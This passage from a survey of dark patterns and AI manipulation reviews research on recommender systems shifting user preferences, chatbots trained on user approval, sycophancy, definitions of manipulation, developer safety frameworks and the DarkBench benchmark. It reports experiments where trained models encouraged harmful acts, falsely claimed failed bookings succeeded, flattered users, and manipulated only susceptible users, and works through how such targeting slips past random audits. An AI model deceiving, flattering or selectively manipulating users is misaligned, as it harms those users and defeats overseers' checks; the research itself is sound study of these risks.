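A crawler records one version of a website, and its count may not hold for visitors who are shown another. Qubit, one of the suppliers in the 2019 crawl, advertised activity notices that shops could tailor to a customer's preferences and background. If a shop shows its false timer only to people who have responded to timers before, a crawler with no shopping history will miss it and undercount. Designs also change as people keep using a product. Di Geronimo and colleagues left out the tedious repetition that some games impose because it seldom appears in the first ten minutes of play.

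Experiments need fixed screens too. Luguri and Strahilevitz showed everyone in a condition the same design and measured the average effect. A company that learns which design works on each customer, as Fogg predicted in 2006, could have a larger effect than that average. Dana's chatbot has no fixed screen to test, and researchers later built separate benchmarks for chatbots.

The meaning of a total depends on the unit counted. The crawl found about 1.4 dark patterns per affected site and the app study found 7.4 per app, but these figures are not directly comparable because the two teams had different rules about what to include and when to count a design again. A total also gives every item the same weight. Low-stock messages were 20 times as common as subscriptions that were hard to cancel, but a customer stuck in a subscription may lose far more than one who hurries to buy a shirt. To estimate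 harm, researchers would also need to know how many people encounter each design, how many change their behaviour because of it, and what they lose.

The measured effect of a dark pattern can depend on which neutral version it is compared with. In the cookie experiment, adding detailed choices to the first page reduced consent by up to 20 percentage points, nearly as much as removing "reject all" increased it. A banner with those choices and a simpler one with two equal buttons could both be honest, but a dark pattern would show a larger effect when compared with the detailed banner. Strahilevitz proposes that regulators adopt a principle of symmetry, under which refusing should be as easy as accepting. This would rule out many unfair comparisons, but both banners could satisfy it.

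Finally, a recorded choice is useful evidence only if the person meant to make it. Half of those who accepted the plan through the trick question did not know they had accepted it. Nouwens and colleagues cite an experiment by Utz and colleagues in which acceptance rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the options were already selected. Many of those people may just have wanted the pop-up to go away, so their clicks show that the default worked but not which options they preferred.

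Researchers can deal with part of this problem by asking people how much money they would want for sharing their data, and then offering them less. Anyone who takes the smaller amount has gone against the preference she stated. But this method requires a moment when she accepts or declines, and there may be no such moment to record if Dana puts off cancelling for another month or tells the chatbot something private.

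## How training gives AI systems a reason to influence users, 2020 to 2026

The dark patterns that researchers counted and tested were mostly fixed designs that a company had written, bought or picked from a test. AI safety researchers worried about software that keeps adjusting itself to raise a score, such as the number of clicks. When the score depends on what people do, the software can raise it by serving them better or by changing them so that they are easier to please or predict, even if nobody intends the change. If Dana's company trained its chatbot on whether customers were still subscribed a month later, training would make it more likely to use any wording that kept them subscribed, including a plea no employee had thought of.

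### Recommender systems that change their audience

A recommender system chooses which articles, videos or products each user sees. If developers score it on how accurately it predicts clicks, it can raise its score by learning what people like, or by narrowing their interests until their clicks are easy to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the second effect auto-induced distributional shift, a term for any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. Such a change can be harmless or even intended, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer.

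Krueger and colleagues also distinguished having an incentive from acting on it. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score, but it stays hidden if the learning algorithm cannot detect it, for instance because the algorithm optimises only for the immediate result of each action. They built a small game to test which algorithms keep the incentive hidden. In each round the program cooperates or defects, and cooperating lowers that round's score by half a point but raises the next round's by a full point. A program that maximises only the current round's score should always defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

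Then they kept the goal the same and changed only the training procedure, adding population-based training. This method runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Copies that had cooperated started the next round with an advantage, so they tended to survive, and large populations often ended up cooperating.

In a simple simulated news recommender, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues had programmed these users to become more interested in whatever topic they saw. The experiment therefore shows that a routine technical choice can lead a system to exploit such an effect if it exists, but it is not evidence that real readers respond this way. The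 researchers tried to prevent the problem by rotating the programs among copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the game but not in the recommender.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning, trial-and-error training that can reward results many steps later. On simulated users, the long-term system achieved more engagement (7.49 against 5.71). It shifted users' tastes towards ones that made their choices less random, which made the users easier to satisfy. Measured by the tastes users had started with, the same recommendations scored −0.08 for the long-term system and 1.99 for the short-term one.

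Tastes also change without a recommender, so a change alone is not a sign of manipulation. As a baseline, the researchers estimated how tastes would develop if users saw random recommendations. They then trained another long-term system to do well by users' current tastes, their original tastes and the baseline tastes. Its engagement fell to 5.28, while its score by the original tastes rose to 6.21. Part of that improvement was guaranteed because training directly rewarded it. The researchers acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that a long-term system would act on its incentive, and that nobody had yet measured how often this happens in practice.

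### When preferences depend on the system

These experiments left open which version of a person a system should try to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of that question.

They started from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a system that makes a series of decisions. It contains a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each new situation, and one fixed reward function that scores every step. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how she judges what happens. This changes the model in two ways:

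- Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so one action can score well with the person as she is today and badly with the person she becomes.
- The rule for what happens next becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). This is the probability of the next situation s′ and the next cognitive state θ′, given the present ones and the system's action a. What the person will want tomorrow therefore depends partly on what the system does today.

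The main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first he would hate to see one, so showing it to him scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, so it is rewarded for converting him. Bob would never have agreed to this at the first step, though he is delighted by the third. No course of action is best by both his original and his new preferences.

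The developer must choose whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences, and can still reward influence |
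| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her improve further, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often permits little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Less capable, and can still reward clickbait |
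| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose, and it can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

Using a person's initial preferences can leave her unhappy, although it seems the safest choice because the system gains nothing by making her easier to please. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial preference would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

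Making the system plan less far ahead helps only sometimes. Some kinds of influence take many steps, so a short-sighted system can't learn them, and others reduce its reward too much at first to be worthwhile. For a simple class of cases with two cognitive states, Carroll and colleagues proved that influence becomes the best plan once the system looks far enough ahead, provided the changed person yields a higher average reward per step than the unchanged one ever could. But only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid clickbait, which wins the next click but loses the reader's trust later.

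The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing. From the policies that pass, it picks one that no alternative improves on for every version. This would allow a tutor to change a student in ways that every version of her would welcome. In Bob's case, the only policy that qualifies is doing nothing.

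All these examples are invented, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. The model also requires a clear definition of "doing nothing", which is hard to give for a chatbot that has to reply. The model's most useful result may be that it can identify an incentive to influence someone but can't determine whether that influence is manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with exactly the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable, so the judgment depends on facts the model leaves out.

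### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary training on human ratings closest to the final-reward objective, because people rate a chatbot's reply after reading it. Anything in the reply that wins the reader over counts in its favour. Companies can also train on their own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect, instead of paying raters.

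Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what this could lead to. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. They then trained it on the replies that got especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process until approval stopped rising. There were four settings:

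- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- In travel booking, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- Users unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, were happier afterwards if they did it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
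- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

Williams and colleagues reran the therapy-like setting with only 2% of users rewarding bad advice, since it is unrealistic to assume that all users would. The background descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other descriptions suggested independence. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned to do this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

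The countermeasures worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. The researchers also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it began steering users away from booking instead, which is harder to spot. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference. When the researchers asked for written reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful replies as being for the user's good.

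This is strong evidence that the incentive exists and that models can learn to act on it through ordinary training methods. It is much weaker evidence of how real people would respond. Language models supplied all the ratings, and Williams and colleagues admit that the setting with undecided users is unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges because training on longer ones was unstable.

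### Why targeting pays: an invented example

An example with invented numbers shows why a system would single out a few people. A chatbot has 1,000 users, 20 of whom are susceptible to manipulation. An honest reply gets 0.6 points of approval from any user. A manipulative reply gets 0.9 from a susceptible user and 0.3 from the others, who find it off-putting.

| Policy | Calculation | Total approval |
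|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 1,000 × 0.6 | 600 |
| Manipulate everyone | 20 × 0.9 + 980 × 0.3 | 312 |
| Manipulate only the susceptible | 20 × 0.9 + 980 × 0.6 | 606 |

Manipulating everyone nearly halves the total, so training would discourage it. Targeted manipulation gives a total only 1% higher than honesty, but training that maximises the total will favour it if the system can find it. A manager who watches average approval would see a slight improvement.

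The chatbot can raise its score by targeting susceptible users even if it sometimes misidentifies them. Manipulating a susceptible user adds 0.3 points and manipulating anyone else subtracts 0.3, so its score rises whenever more than half of the people it manipulates are susceptible.

If an auditor reads the conversations of 50 users chosen at random, each has a 98% chance of not being susceptible, so the chance that the sample includes none of the 20 is 0.98^50, or about 36%. In that case, every reply the auditor reads will be honest. Checking 150 users would cut that chance to below 5%, but the sample would contain only three susceptible users on average, and the auditor would still have to recognise the manipulation in their conversations.

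### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has tried a version of this on real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of messages got one. The researchers chose this reaction partly because new users who gave it more often were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. They then trained the chatbot to score highly on predicted Love reactions, helpfulness and safety.

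They randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot. Compared with the version trained without the heart score, the one that gave it a small weight received 9.7% more hearts, and the one that gave it three times that weight received 28% more. The replies became more positive and bubbly. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the chatbot began repeating sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation. According to the paper's introduction, the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but according to its results section, both scores fell, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts rose.

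*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, describes a similar problem. The team built models to predict whether users would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up, but found that the predictions were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and thanks are common, and not to give one after a clarifying question, even a useful one. After an experiment failed, the team used these predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

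Both reports confirm that models trained on approval learn easy ways to get it. Neither tested whether the chatbot treated susceptible people differently, or whether anyone's beliefs or preferences changed, so the targeting that Williams and colleagues found is still a result about simulated users.

### How sycophancy arises

Sycophancy is the best-documented result of this incentive. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. The paper also found that people in existing human ratings were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. Both people and the reward models trained to imitate them sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

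Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a preference makes a model more sycophantic. An idealised version of training on ratings multiplies the probability of each possible reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in 20 of every 100 replies, and agreeing replies get on average twice the weight of corrections. Training then raises the rate of agreement from 20% to 33% (40/120). If the model had agreed in only 1 of every 100 replies, the same training would raise the rate to about 2%. Such training amplifies a tendency the model already has, and the effect is largest when the model's replies are fairly evenly split between agreeing and correcting.

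Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreement got the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Ratings therefore discourage sycophancy more often than they encourage it, at least on questions with a right answer. The researchers suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, as always happens with user feedback, but they did not test this.

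In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta point out that agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. They used an LLM judge (a language model that scores other models' replies) to check three large collections of human ratings. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but the most common result was a tie. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user had a valid point.

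The results also depended on who was rating. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, members of the public voting in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. Raters in a collection designed to capture diverse values from five countries favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. This suggests that training on human ratings does not always produce flattery, but the study trained no models on these ratings and can't show how much a small preference would grow.

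Developers increasingly replace human raters with LLM judges, which can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write scoring instructions for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" were to favour replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained under 20 such sets of instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% under instructions that favoured the opposite values. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to produce this effect, so an average set of instructions would probably have a smaller one.

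Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the stage at which sycophancy begins. They tested 13 versions of open models, from base models, which have only learned to continue text, to finished assistants. On multiple-choice questions, every base model shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But base models mostly kept their answer when the user replied that it seemed wrong, and every assistant changed its answer more often than the base model it came from. Training on approval can explain at most part of the shift towards suggested answers, which base models learn from the text they imitate. It is a more plausible explanation for why assistants give in to objections, although later training includes other steps,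 such as imitating example conversations, that could also contribute.

A chatbot can also become more sycophantic without any further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 finished models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14, by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Giving a model someone else's profile made little difference. Many assistants now store such information about their users, so a company that never trains on its customers' approval may still have a chatbot that agrees more readily with the users it has the most information about.

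## Defining manipulation by AI systems, 2021 to 2026

A chatbot can learn to flatter from human ratings or from the text it imitates, even if nobody at the company wants it to. Older accounts of manipulation fit this case poorly because they mostly describe one person trying to influence another. Starting in 2021, researchers wrote definitions meant to cover unplanned influence as well.

### Definitions written for AI

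An early one came from DeepMind, where Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, considered systems that act only by producing text. On their definition, a system manipulates someone if she responds to its message in a way that benefits the system, and does so for at least one of these reasons:

- The message bypassed her rational deliberation.
- It left her with a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a misplaced emotion.
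- It put her under pressure, because the system would make her pay some cost for refusing.

"Benefit" here means a better score on whatever the developers trained the system to do. Kenton and colleagues included this condition to separate manipulation from error. If a chatbot misleads someone by chance and its score doesn't improve as a result, it has only made a mistake. Under their definition, a system can manipulate someone without intending to. They also left intention out of their definition of deception, which they adapted from one that biologists use for animal signals, so a white lie or a misleading silence can count as deceptive whatever the motive.

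The reasons on the list correspond to rival philosophical accounts, which Kenton and colleagues combined because each misses some cases. They admit that the resulting definition is broad enough to cover a sad story, or a joke that works by briefly misleading the listener. They accept this because they would rather know about every such behaviour and then decide which ones matter. Klenk objects that different forms of manipulation need different remedies. A disclaimer might deal with hidden influence but would do nothing about pressure, so a developer who promises a non-manipulative product would still have to explain which form it avoids.

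Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, did not settle on a definition. They described four features that one might include:

- Incentives: influencing people in this way would raise the system's reward in training.
- Intent: the system behaves as if it were planning how the influence will serve its objective.
- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
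- Harm: the influence leaves people worse off.

They discuss captology and deceptive design as related subjects, but note that people generally craft deceptive designs by hand. Their own work is about behaviour that a system learns.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) drew more heavily on research into human-computer interaction, including Fogg and Nass's experiment on flattery. It defines a model's output as manipulative if the output is likely to influence what people do, believe or prefer, works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to weaken people's ability to decide for themselves. These conditions all concern the output and its probable effects, so nobody has to prove what the developer or the model intended.

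El-Sayed and colleagues also sorted the mechanisms of persuasion into six groups and ranked them by risk. Deception and strategies such as gaslighting, which makes people doubt their sense of reality, rank highest. Human-like behaviour, trust and rapport, and changes to how choices are presented rank in the middle. Personalisation ranks lowest, because fitting a sound argument to people's concerns does not weaken their reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that personalisation can make other mechanisms more effective. That seems a bigger problem than the ranking implies, because chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues learned to manipulate only susceptible simulated users.

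Klenk prefers a single criterion, indifference. On this view, influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and its method was not chosen in order to show people relevant reasons. A campaign that picks photographs of foreign-looking people because they stir up hatred and win votes is manipulative, whether or not its staff want to deceive voters. Klenk compares manipulators to bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, people who do not care whether what they say is true. One can also apply the criterion to software by asking what a method of influence is for. A recommender that shows people whatever holds their attention functions manipulatively, even if nobody set out to trick them.

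### Three cases

Examples make the differences between these definitions and the older concepts easier to see. A travel website's checkout page has a pre-ticked box that adds $15 of insurance. A designer set it that way because more customers then buy the insurance.

A chatbot tells Dana that her plan for a café is brilliant, although the plan leaves out the rent. Its developers trained it on ratings, hoping for useful answers, but the raters rewarded praise.

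A campaign group runs a chatbot that argues for a new tram line. It tells every visitor that it supports the tram, and everything it says is true, but it never mentions that similar lines went far over budget.

| Test | Ticked box | Flattering chatbot | Tram chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose intent? | The designer's | Nobody's, unless choosing the ratings counts | The campaign's |
| Is the influence hidden? | The box is visible but easy to miss | The praise is open, but the reason for it is not | The aim is open, but the missing facts are not |
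| Is it against the user's interest? | Yes, if she did not want insurance | Yes, if she acts on the praise | It depends on whether the tram is a good idea |
| Does it bypass reason? | Yes, if she never considers the box | Partly, and philosophers disagree about charm | No, but she reasons from incomplete information |

### Whose intent

Fogg's idea of inherited intent works for the box, which inherits its intent from the designer, and for the tram chatbot, which inherits it from the campaign. It doesn't work for the flattering chatbot, because nobody decided that the software should change Dana's opinion of her plan.

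Kenton and colleagues replace the requirement of intent with a requirement that the system benefit. The chatbot seems to meet this requirement, since praise raised its score in training. But a finished chatbot usually earns no reward when Dana smiles at her screen, so "benefit" has to refer to its training. Carroll and colleagues add that the training objective alone can be a poor guide to whether a system manipulates. For example, when a model learns to continue text from novels, no reader's response affects its score. If it copies a guilt trip from one of those novels, Kenton and colleagues' definition would seem to class this as an error rather than manipulation, although the reader feels the same guilt. Carroll and colleagues therefore want to examine the whole training process, including the data, which outsiders can rarely do.

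Researchers can map a system's incentives with a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show how the system's decisions affect the world and the reward it receives. For the flattering chatbot, one path runs from the reply to the rater's mood, then to the rating, and then to the reward. This path shows that the chatbot has an incentive to influence the rater's mood, but not that it has learned to act on that incentive.

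Carroll and colleagues see a reason to keep some notion of intent, because without it a single harmful reply that a system tried at random during training could count as manipulation. Ashton, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed conditions for intent modelled on criminal law: the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. The flattering chatbot clearly had alternatives, but whether it foresaw anything is hard to establish without understanding its internal workings. Adaptation is easier to detect. If Dana says that she dislikes praise and the chatbot finds another way to win her approval, its behaviour looks more like planning than habit. There is no agreed threshold for how much adaptation is enough to show intent.

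Klenk's criterion requires neither a plan nor a person, but it may be too broad. If developers train a model to win approval, that aim explains its accurate replies as well as its flattering ones, and Klenk admits that generative AI might be manipulative by nature. As one remedy, Klenk suggests comparing what a system said with what it would have said if its aim had been to reveal reasons. In Dana's case, the second reply would mention the rent, and the difference between the two replies is evidence of manipulation. The test is promising for individual replies, but someone has to write the ideal reply, which is much harder for advice about a marriage than for a missing item in a budget.

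A defender of inherited intent can reply that the company supplied the intent when it chose the training signal. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that a manipulator need only intend some aim and be reckless about how she achieves it. Klenk makes a similar point about website owners who let software choose their designs, since they want sales and do not care how the page produces them. A company that trains a chatbot to win hearts or keep subscribers is in a similar position. Wanting people to come back is an intent to change their behaviour, so the chatbot also meets Fogg's definition of a persuasive technology.

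This reply is convincing when the signal is retention or users' reactions, as in Meta's experiment with heart emojis. It is less convincing when a company told its raters to reward accuracy and they rewarded praise anyway, because the company did not intend that result. The company may still be to blame under Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's rule about predictable harm, since Sharma and colleagues had shown by 2023 that ratings can favour flattery. Carroll and colleagues likewise insist that talking about a system's intent does not absolve its designers.

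Even where this argument succeeds, the choice of training signal can show only who is responsible for manipulation, not which replies are manipulative. The same company, with the same intent, is behind every reply the chatbot gives, including the blunt and useful ones.

### Whether the influence is hidden

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she does not. By this reasoning, the father's open guilt trip about the holiday would count as coercion, although his daughter remains free to stay at home.

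Like Klenk, they ask what people have to be unaware of. It could be how the system makes decisions, how developers trained it, or that a system is involved at all. Dana can see that the chatbot is praising her, but probably does not know that raters taught it to. If ignorance of the training is enough, almost every chatbot reply is covert, because few users know how developers trained the chatbot. If not, the flattery is open and passes the test.

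The ticked box is in plain view, so its influence is hidden only from customers who overlook it. The tram chatbot tells visitors which side it is on. This warns them that it may be leaving something out but does not tell them what.

El-Sayed and colleagues quote the hidden-influence account with approval, and Daniel Susser, one of the philosophers who proposed it, worked on their paper. But their own three conditions do not mention covertness, so an investigator does not have to find out what each user knew, and the definition can cover an obvious guilt trip.

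### Whether it harms the user

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two ways in which persuasion can harm someone. An outcome harm is a bad result, such as money lost on a café. A process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy or reasoning, even if no bad result follows. In their scheme, rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can cause outcome harm, as when someone gives excellent reasons for serving a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer drew a similar distinction between individual welfare and autonomy as grounds for objecting to dark patterns.

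A traveller who wanted insurance anyway loses nothing because of the pre-ticked box, though she may still not have made the choice herself. Dana suffers an outcome harm if she signs a lease because of the praise. If she forgets about the café the next day, she suffers at most a process harm. A voter who reads the tram chatbot's arguments may end up better or worse off, depending on how the tram affects her.

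To establish an outcome harm, an investigator has to know what would have happened otherwise. The website could easily test this by showing some customers an empty box, but in Dana's case someone has to decide what the chatbot should have said. Carroll and colleagues warn that choosing the comparison can involve a political judgement, because people's views also change without the system, and someone has to decide whether those changes were good. Some products are also meant to influence their users. Software that orders maths exercises to help students learn, for example, has an incentive to change what they believe.

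El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm partly because outcomes vary so much from person to person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They also argue that people agree more on whether manipulation is wrong than on which outcomes are bad. This agreement is of limited use, however, because people can still disagree about what counts as manipulation. Klenk adds that the common belief that manipulation damages autonomy still lacks empirical support.

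Akbulut and colleagues turned the distinction into two measurements. They count manipulative cues in a model's replies (propensity) as a proxy for process harm, and measure changes in people's beliefs and behaviour (efficacy) as a proxy for outcome harm. Both proxies are imprecise, since a cue may have no effect on the reader, and someone who changes her mind may have learned something true. Because of the second problem, they call the latter measurement "persuasive" efficacy, not manipulative efficacy. Their definition describes manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing a person's reasoning, which restores some of what the 2024 definition had left out, but counting cues cannot show whether anything was deliberate.

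### Whether it bypasses reason

The pre-ticked box bypasses reason if the customer never thinks about insurance. The case is less clear if she reads the label and leaves the tick because she can't be bothered to decide. El-Sayed and colleagues list defaults among their mechanisms and place them in the middle group for risk. They sensibly do not treat every default as manipulative, since a form has to start in some state. Carroll and colleagues mention organ donor forms, where changing the default greatly increases registrations and arguably does good.

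Flattery is a problem for this test. Klenk lists charm among the forms of manipulation that do not seem to bypass reason, and Dana may think carefully about the praise before believing it. Kenton and colleagues can still count the flattery as manipulation, because they require only one of their three causes and it leaves her with a false belief about her plan. El-Sayed and colleagues list praise and sycophancy as features that build trust and rapport. On their definition, the reply to Dana is manipulative mainly because it misrepresents the plan. Honest praise for a good plan would not be manipulative, even though it could please her just as much.

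The tram chatbot is the hardest of the cases. It offers relevant facts, which fits El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of rational persuasion. But they also list cherry-picking as a mechanism of persuasion, because it can draw attention away from more important facts. In Carroll and colleagues' example of manipulation through true statements, someone who wants to keep a traveller off a plane tells her about real recent crashes, which gives her a false idea of the danger.

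By Klenk's criterion, the tram chatbot looks manipulative if the campaign chose its facts because they win votes. By the same reasoning, a defence lawyer's closing speech might also count as manipulative, and so might dressing up for a job interview, which Klenk elsewhere gives as an example of influence that does not look like manipulation. But the lawyer has an opponent who will bring up what he left out, while a voter alone with a chatbot may not hear from the other side.

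It seems most reasonable to count open advocacy with true facts as persuasion unless it omits something that would change the reader's conclusion and that she has no reason to expect. By that standard, the missing budget figures matter more than the chatbot's tone. The standard also affects how to read the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues. Their control group read cards that favoured one side instead of talking to a chatbot, and the chatbots argued for one side too. The comparison can show what a chatbot adds to one-sided information, but it is not designed to detect manipulation that works purely by selecting facts.

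### Developers' safety frameworks

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the capabilities they consider most dangerous and the precautions they will take if a model reaches them. An early version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that version's most serious threshold for persuasion, which was content that could get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests.

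OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) dropped persuasion as a category. OpenAI explained that the framework now covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and that persuasion does not meet its criteria. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI does not say which of these criteria persuasion fails, although gradual changes in people's opinions would be least likely to meet the last.

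OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and cited its work on standards and state laws for labelling AI-generated content. It said that its rules forbid using its products to manipulate political views, and that it would keep studying persuasion and investigating influence operations. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

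Mowshowitz found this unconvincing, since the need for a social response does not excuse the company from measuring what its own models can do. He also objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", its label for risks that need more study before it can track them. This criticism is stronger, because uncertainty about how persuasion might cause severe harm seems a good reason to put it there. The research category for long-range autonomy still covers one part of persuasion, tricking people into helping with an attack.

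The Next Web reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, still linked to the April 2025 announcement. As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement, so persuasion remains outside the framework. However, OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has a risk tier for harmful manipulation, along with tiers for cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

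Five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. A representative told the news site Axios that the company had developed new tests for harmful manipulation (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

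The level is still in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to make severe, large-scale harm more likely. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory because research is at an early stage. It recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, reasoning that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI had used a similar idea, that society has to deal with persuasion, to justify leaving persuasion out, but slow harm is a better reason for lighter precautions than for not tracking the risk at all.

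Google DeepMind places the manipulation level under misuse, which covers people who use a model to cause harm. A group that used a model to turn voters against an election result could fall under it. A chatbot that learned from ratings to flatter millions of people would not, because nobody is misusing the chatbot. The framework's misalignment section covers models that might undermine human control or speed up AI research. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google, had defined manipulation by its likely effects, but the company's framework covers it only when someone means to cause harm.

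## Dark patterns in chatbots: taxonomies and benchmarks, 2025 and 2026

A safety framework that covers manipulation needs a way to measure it. Starting in 2025, researchers tried to count dark patterns in chatbots, as the 2019 crawl had done for shopping websites. Some wrote messages likely to draw out each pattern, sent them to many models and classified the replies. Others checked which patterns from the older lists could occur in a conversation, or asked users what chatbots had said to them.

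### DarkBench

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, built the first benchmark of this kind, a fixed set of test messages for comparing models. It covers six categories:

- Brand bias favours the developer's own products. Asked about the best chatbot available, Meta's Llama 3 70B described only Llama.
- User retention tries to create a sense of friendship. When someone asked for a chat every day, Llama 3 70B replied that it would be delighted.
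- Sycophancy reinforces a user's false beliefs, such as a suspicion that the Earth is flat.
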